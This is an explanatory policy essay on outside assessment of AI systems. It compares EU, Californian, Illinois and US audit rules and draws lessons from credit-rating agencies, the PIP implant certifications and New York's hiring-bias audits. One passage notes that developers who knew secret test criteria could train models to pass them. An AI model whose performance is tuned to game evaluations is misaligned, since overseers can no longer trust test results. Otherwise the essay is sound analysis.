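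Software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit also counts as high-risk under the act, but its maker can do the assessment itself. The maker checks its own documents and quality management against the act's requirements and signs a declaration. The same applies to software that monitors students for forbidden behaviour during tests. It is unclear whether this category includes AI detectors that check essays written at home. If it does, vendors could still assess their own detectors.

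A maker of face recognition systems may do its own assessment if it has fully applied official European standards. Otherwise, a notified body must do it. Notified bodies must be independent of the companies they assess and may not sell them consulting. The maker pays the fee, but it must declare that it has not sent the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse. These rules make it harder to shop around for a favourable result. They also matter more than similar rules would in California, because a product that needs a certificate cannot go on sale without one.

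The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the European standards were not ready.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for serious risks, and can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Position Statement*, from the European think tank interface, argued that the code should require third-party assessment by default.

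A developer that signs the final code, published in July 2025, must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. Under the code, evaluators should have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and good information security.

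The second exception is understandable while so few people can do this work. But the developer runs the search and decides who is suitable, so it could set conditions that few evaluators would meet. A developer that uses the exception must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment, which makes little difference if it was already confident. Clearer rules on who counts as qualified would help. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on this, which *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes.

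### How the rules compare

| Rule | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Who may do it | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | IVOs, once the state designates them | The client | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors, for covered audits from 2029 | The client | Suggested fixes |
| Illinois act | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Auditors who follow accepted standards | State officials, with a summary for the public | Officials have evidence to act on |
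| US draft of June 2026 | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers | Federally licensed IVOs | The federal centre | Referral to the attorney general, and possibly court |
| EU AI Act, products that need a notified body | Yes | A notified body | The maker, with refusals shared among notified bodies | The product cannot go on sale |
| EU AI Act, most other high-risk uses | No | The maker | The maker, and regulators who ask | The maker must fix the fault before selling |
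| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer and the AI Office | The developer must take it into account |

When an outsider does the assessment, the company being assessed generally chooses and pays them. None of these rules creates a common fund like the one in Gujarat. In a June 2026 policy framework that the California committee quotes, Anthropic proposed something closer to it, with government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Anthropic also wanted evaluators to publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluators disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Neither Illinois nor California requires the auditor to publish anything.

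The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, overlook the most important sources of risk, or neglect the harms that most affect people. California's legislature made SB 813 less protective of companies by removing the presumption of reasonable care. The June draft in Congress best covers the important sources of risk, because an IVO would assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate as well as whether the developer kept its promises.

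These laws and proposals all do less about everyday harms. The Illinois act and the federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from a few very large developers, and neither would help someone rejected by a biased recruitment tool. In California, an auditor of that tool would have to register only if the audit concerned controls that state law requires, and in the EU the tool's maker could do its own assessment. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Center has made the same criticism of the AI industry's own proposals, saying they may miss harms to civil rights.

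Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's AI Governance Lab, has also argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Illinois will be a test of her claim, because if an auditor there reports that a developer skipped its own safety tests, the developer can still release the model unless the attorney general acts.

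## What goes wrong when regulators rely on private assessors?

A company that chooses to buy an audit usually wants information or customers' trust, and a bad audit will not provide either for long. If the law requires an audit before the company can sell its product, even a bad audit is worth paying for because it lets the company sell. Regulators have relied on private assessors in this way for decades in bond markets and medical devices, and more recently in hiring software.

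### The regulatory licence

The law professor Frank Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, called this permission a "regulatory license". He explains it with an imaginary firm that grades meat. Shoppers cannot easily judge meat, so they pay for grades as long as the grades are accurate. If the firm gives good grades to bad meat, it loses their trust and then its income. This changes when the government rules that people may buy only Grade A meat and approves a few firms to award the grade. The firm can now pass meat full of fat and filler, as long as the government does not withdraw its approval. Shoppers may think little of the grade, but they can't buy meat without it. The approved firms can also raise their prices, because they have few competitors.

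The earlier example of good and poor audits shows how strong this effect can be. A good audit was worth 100 to the buyer as information, and a poor one 20. Suppose a manufacturer now needs an audit before it can sell its product, and the right to sell is worth 500. A careful auditor fails one product in five, so hiring one gives the manufacturer 100 in information and an average of 400 from the right to sell, for a total of 500. A careless auditor passes everything, so hiring one gives the manufacturer 20 in information and the full 500, for a total of 520. The manufacturer does better with the careless auditor even if it knows which auditor is which. Telling buyers more about the quality of auditors, which helps in a market for lemons, would not help here.

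Partnoy wanted to explain why credit-rating agencies were thriving while, in his view, their ratings gave investors less and less information. Ratings had become more important in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, both periods when regulators were writing them into rules. For example, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule required money market funds to keep 97% of their securities in the top short-term rating category, so fund managers needed the ratings even when they thought they were wrong.

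Defenders of the agencies reply that ratings predict which borrowers will default. Between 1900 and 1943, 10% of the debt in Moody's top category defaulted, compared with over 40% in a much lower one. Partnoy (2017) answers in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that anyone could produce ratings with some predictive power by following market prices and the news. This is a good answer for bonds traded every day, but a weaker one for a small town's bonds, which may have no recent price.

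In 1995 a senior executive at the rating agency Moody's called regulators' use of ratings a "chronic sickness" in his business, even though the rules helped keep competitors out.

### What Congress changed in 2010

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics of the rating agencies disagreed about the remedy. As *Ratings Reform* (2011) explains, those who saw the agencies as gatekeepers wanted to make them more liable for bad ratings, or to stop issuers from choosing who rated them. Those who accepted Partnoy's theory wanted to take ratings out of the rules. In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress tried both to make the agencies more liable and to remove ratings from the rules.

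Under American securities law, investors can sue an expert whose false statement appears, with the expert's consent, in the official documents for a bond sale. The SEC had exempted approved rating agencies from this liability. Congress repealed the exemption, and the agencies responded by refusing consent. This immediately affected sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from loans such as car loans, because SEC rules required them to disclose any rating that a sale depended on. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2010) reported that issuers were briefly unable to sell new bonds.

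The SEC gave way on 22 July, the day the repeal took effect, by telling Ford's finance company that it would not enforce the disclosure rule for six months. In November it extended the promise indefinitely because, according to its letter *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), the agencies still refused their consent and registered sales could not go ahead without the extension. The promise was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other campaigners asked the SEC to reverse it.

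Partnoy considers this a case of private firms dictating to their regulator, which then ignored Congress. The SEC had a serious reason to give in, since a frozen market for car loans could have hurt many people who had nothing to do with ratings. But it acted so quickly that nobody found out whether the agencies would have held out for a month, or whether a smaller agency would have accepted liability to win the business.

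Removing ratings from the rules went somewhat better. Bank regulators now expect banks to analyze bonds themselves and to treat a rating as only one source of evidence. But Congress left ratings in federal laws on highway and water projects, and its instructions did not apply to the states. Many investors also kept ratings in their own policies out of habit. California's public pension fund relied more heavily on the three big agencies in 2015 than it had before.

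The agencies' business did not suffer. Moody's share price rose about 355% between the signing of the act and January 2017, while the S&P 500 rose 112%. A rise in borrowing would also have helped. The three largest agencies' share of all outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC (2025).

Congress also created an office at the SEC to examine the agencies every year. In 2024 the office found that an analyst at one of the three largest agencies had voted on a company's rating while owning the company's securities. The agency had reported this itself and dismissed the analyst. At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales had talked to an analyst about the need to change many ratings, and a rating committee then met at short notice. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings. The SEC does not name the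 agencies in these findings, so investors cannot avoid the ones that break the rules. Partnoy filed a freedom of information request for the names withheld from earlier reports, and the SEC refused it.

### The PIP breast implants

European law gives notified bodies a similar power, because a company cannot sell breast implants without a certificate from one. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) got its certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. In 2010, investigators discovered that PIP had been passing off industrial silicone as the much more expensive medical kind (Reuters, *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*, 2018). By then, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants (FDAnews, *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*, 2015).

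TÜV said its job was to inspect how PIP made the implants, not to check the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). Few patients could have known the difference. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate likewise covers how a company manages AI rather than the AI product itself, but a company does not need one to sell its product.

PIP was also deceiving its inspectors. Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) reports that the French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud. But the civil courts disagreed for more than a decade about whether TÜV had been careful enough.

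Six distributors and about 1,700 women sued TÜV. In 2013 a French court found it liable and ordered it to start paying compensation while experts worked out the full amount, according to the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. An appeals court cleared TÜV in July 2015, so hundreds of women faced having to repay the money.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to examine devices or make surprise visits, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the court left national courts to decide whether TÜV was liable. Taylor Wessing (2017) warned that those courts would apply different rules. The same inspection could therefore count as negligent in one country but not in another.

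France's highest civil court threw out the 2015 ruling in October 2018. According to Jones Day (2019), it reasoned that because TÜV's side had said it checked PIP's records of raw materials, it should have investigated further. TÜV's side might then have noticed that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. The check is simple arithmetic. For example, a factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only five tonnes of medical gel, most of the implants must contain something else.

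This reasoning gives certifiers an incentive not to check purchase records, because one that never opens them may be harder to blame than one that opens them and misses the fraud. The EU has since reduced the problem by specifying more of what certifiers must do. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which the PIP scandal heavily influenced, requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

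French courts were still ruling on the PIP breast implants thirteen years after they left the market. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the claims of all the women who had received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Other French appeals courts ruled very differently that year. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) announced four more rulings on appeals by both sides.

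### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that about five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 373 employers without a posted audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others could decide that the law did not cover how they used it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score overrule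 other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider cannot see which of them has to publish an audit.

An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. Fines for a continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, but a published audit could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

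The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

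In the first 13 different reports that researchers found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. These figures are weak evidence about hiring software in general, because employers with worse results could keep them private, much as bond issuers can hide a rating they dislike.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public register of audits, so they spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 by November 2024. Some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save their own copies to keep the earlier results. The "bias audits" were also much narrower than their name suggests. They covered race and sex but not disability, age or pregnancy, and some used test data instead of data from an employer's real applicants.

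Many applicants also do not state their race or sex, and leaving them out of an audit can change the result. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and 30 of 100 people who did not state their sex. An audit that left out the last group would give a ratio of 0.9 between the selection rates of women and men, but if everyone in that group were a woman, the true ratio would be 0.75.

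For tools that score applicants, the law has auditors compare how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers out of 200 could get a perfect ratio and still interview nine men and one woman, because the audit does not check the top scorers separately. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

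The state comptroller, New York's chief financial watchdog, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, AI Audits USA reports. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. This seriously weakens a system that depends on complaints, because applicants who don't know about the software have no reason to complain.

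These findings do not show that the auditors were lenient, since many employers may never have hired an auditor. A regulatory licence is valuable only if somebody checks who has it, and in New York hardly anybody did. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

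Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use AI in them (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer there cannot answer a discrimination claim just by pointing to an audit, though the applicant still has to find evidence of discrimination.

### Laws that require detection tools

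Lawmakers have also begun to require a different kind of AI detection from the kind schools buy, based on marks that providers put in their systems' output. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer the public a free tool that finds it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made text as well as images, video and audio, in a form that software can detect. Under a December 2025 draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers would offer a free detector or a similar service.

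Detecting a provider's own mark is a different task from guessing who wrote an essay from its style. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the AI system favours one half. Someone writing without the key will choose from the favoured half about 50% of the time, so a 200-word text will contain about 100 favoured words, and usually between 86 and 114. The chance that a detector would count 140 or more in such a text is less than one in 100 million.

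The provider can calculate the false positive rate from the design, at least approximately, instead of estimating it from samples of human writing. A student with a small English vocabulary should be no more likely to trigger the detector than anyone else, so Liang and colleagues' 2023 results for TOEFL essays are not a reason to distrust detectors of this kind.

Each of these tools finds only its own provider's mark, so if a provider's systems make a fifth of all AI images, even a perfect tool will miss the other four-fifths. People can also remove some marks by editing or paraphrasing, or use a model that adds none. If the tool finds nothing, the user learns only that one company's mark is absent. California's act would not help a teacher check an essay, because it does not cover text.

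Neither California's law nor the EU's requires a provider to have its tool independently tested before offering it. California's providers must collect users' feedback on how well the tool works, and the state's attorney general or local government lawyers can sue for $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. In the EU, providers judge for themselves whether their marking is good enough, and regulators can investigate afterwards. A company must have a detection tool to comply, but it gains nothing extra if the tool is good. This creates the same danger as a regulatory licence, even though no outside assessor sells anything.

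Outsiders can test these tools much more easily than they can test essay detectors, because they can know where every test image came from. A researcher could make 1,000 images with a provider's system, crop or compress half of them, and count how many the tool recognises. NIST or a university could do this for every large provider and publish the results by name.

### Would public evaluators do better?

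Governments can also do the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, evaluate frontier models. Neither depends on fees from the developers it assesses, so losing a developer's goodwill doesn't reduce its income. Government evaluators can also consult people with classified knowledge of weapons, which few private firms can do.

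But public money is limited too. Britain started its work on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level-two audit costs $1 million or more, so the American budget would have paid for ten at most. Both countries' institutes also began with voluntary agreements, so they needed developers' permission, much as METR does.

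A public evaluator also has to answer to politicians. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2025 the White House told its American counterpart to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Neither body would have been much help to someone worried about biased hiring software. Both decisions may be defensible, but they show how quickly a government can change what its evaluators look for.

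In August 2026 the White House withheld from the public a framework for testing AI models. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its models to pass them. NIST also keeps secret the face photographs it uses in its tests, but it publishes its rules and results. If the criteria are secret as well, outsiders cannot tell how much a pass means or whether all developers had to meet the same standard.

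Public employees can also be poor supervisors. New York's officials missed most of the possible violations that the comptroller found, and the SEC withholds the names of rating agencies that break its rules. In both cases, however, another public body or the public could read a critical report. The comptroller checked the New York officials' work by reviewing the same cases again, as the engineers did with Gujarat's auditors.

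### Why regulators still use private assessors

The best argument for private assessors is that there can be too much work for a government office. At the end of 2023, approved credit rating agencies had about 2.1 million ratings outstanding, according to the SEC, and no government office could easily have produced and updated them all. AI may raise the same problem. If a law covered 4,000 AI systems and a public team could examine 100 a year, the team would examine each system once every 40 years.

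Private firms can also hire specialists quickly and pay them more than most governments do. A legal scholar quoted by Partnoy argued that relying on rating agencies saves the resources of regulators "who are not as well-equipped" to analyse securities. New York's Local Law 144 created a market for bias audits within a few years, and auditors could try methods that a government department might have taken much longer to approve.

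This argument is strongest when the assessor measures something a regulator can check later. A public team that could not examine 4,000 systems could still repeat the tests on 100 of them, chosen at random after the private auditors had reported. An auditor with 40 clients would then expect the team to re-examine one of its audits each year. The argument is weaker for frontier models, which are few enough that governments could plausibly test every one if they had the staff.

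### Should assessors be liable for mistakes?

People harmed by a bad assessment often have no contract with the assessor. The women with PIP implants had not hired TÜV, and a rejected job applicant does not hire the bias auditor. If they can sue, the assessor has to consider their losses as well as its client's wishes. This is partly why Partnoy wants the SEC to carry out Congress's plan for rating agencies.

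Liability rules can protect assessors who make reasonable mistakes. Under the rule that Congress tried to apply to the agencies, an expert has a defence if it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what it said. A similar rule would suit AI evaluation, where careful people often reach wrong conclusions. A court could not easily decide whether the risk from a model had been "low", but it could find out whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and reported both good and bad results.

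Liability can make assessors too cautious. A study that Partnoy cites found that after 2010, rating agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. Some researchers blame the added cost of regulation, though Partnoy is not convinced. An AI evaluator that feared lawsuits might likewise fail sound models, or qualify every finding so heavily that readers learned nothing from the report.

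Small organisations could not pay large damages. S&P, a large rating agency, agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states over its ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A claim of that size would bankrupt almost any AI evaluator, and the victims would recover only a small part of their losses. Insurance could cover more of those losses, but an insurer would need to know roughly how often evaluators make serious mistakes, and nobody has measured that for frontier AI.

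Assessors may also refuse to work, as the rating agencies did. Their refusal succeeded because bond sellers needed ratings and three firms issued nearly all of them. Frontier AI has few qualified evaluators. If a law required an audit and those evaluators refused to sign one, the government would have to waive the requirement or stop companies from releasing models. Partnoy argues that once people rely on a private assessment, stopping is difficult and costly. A legislature would therefore find it easier to make AI auditors accept liability before companies need their reports.
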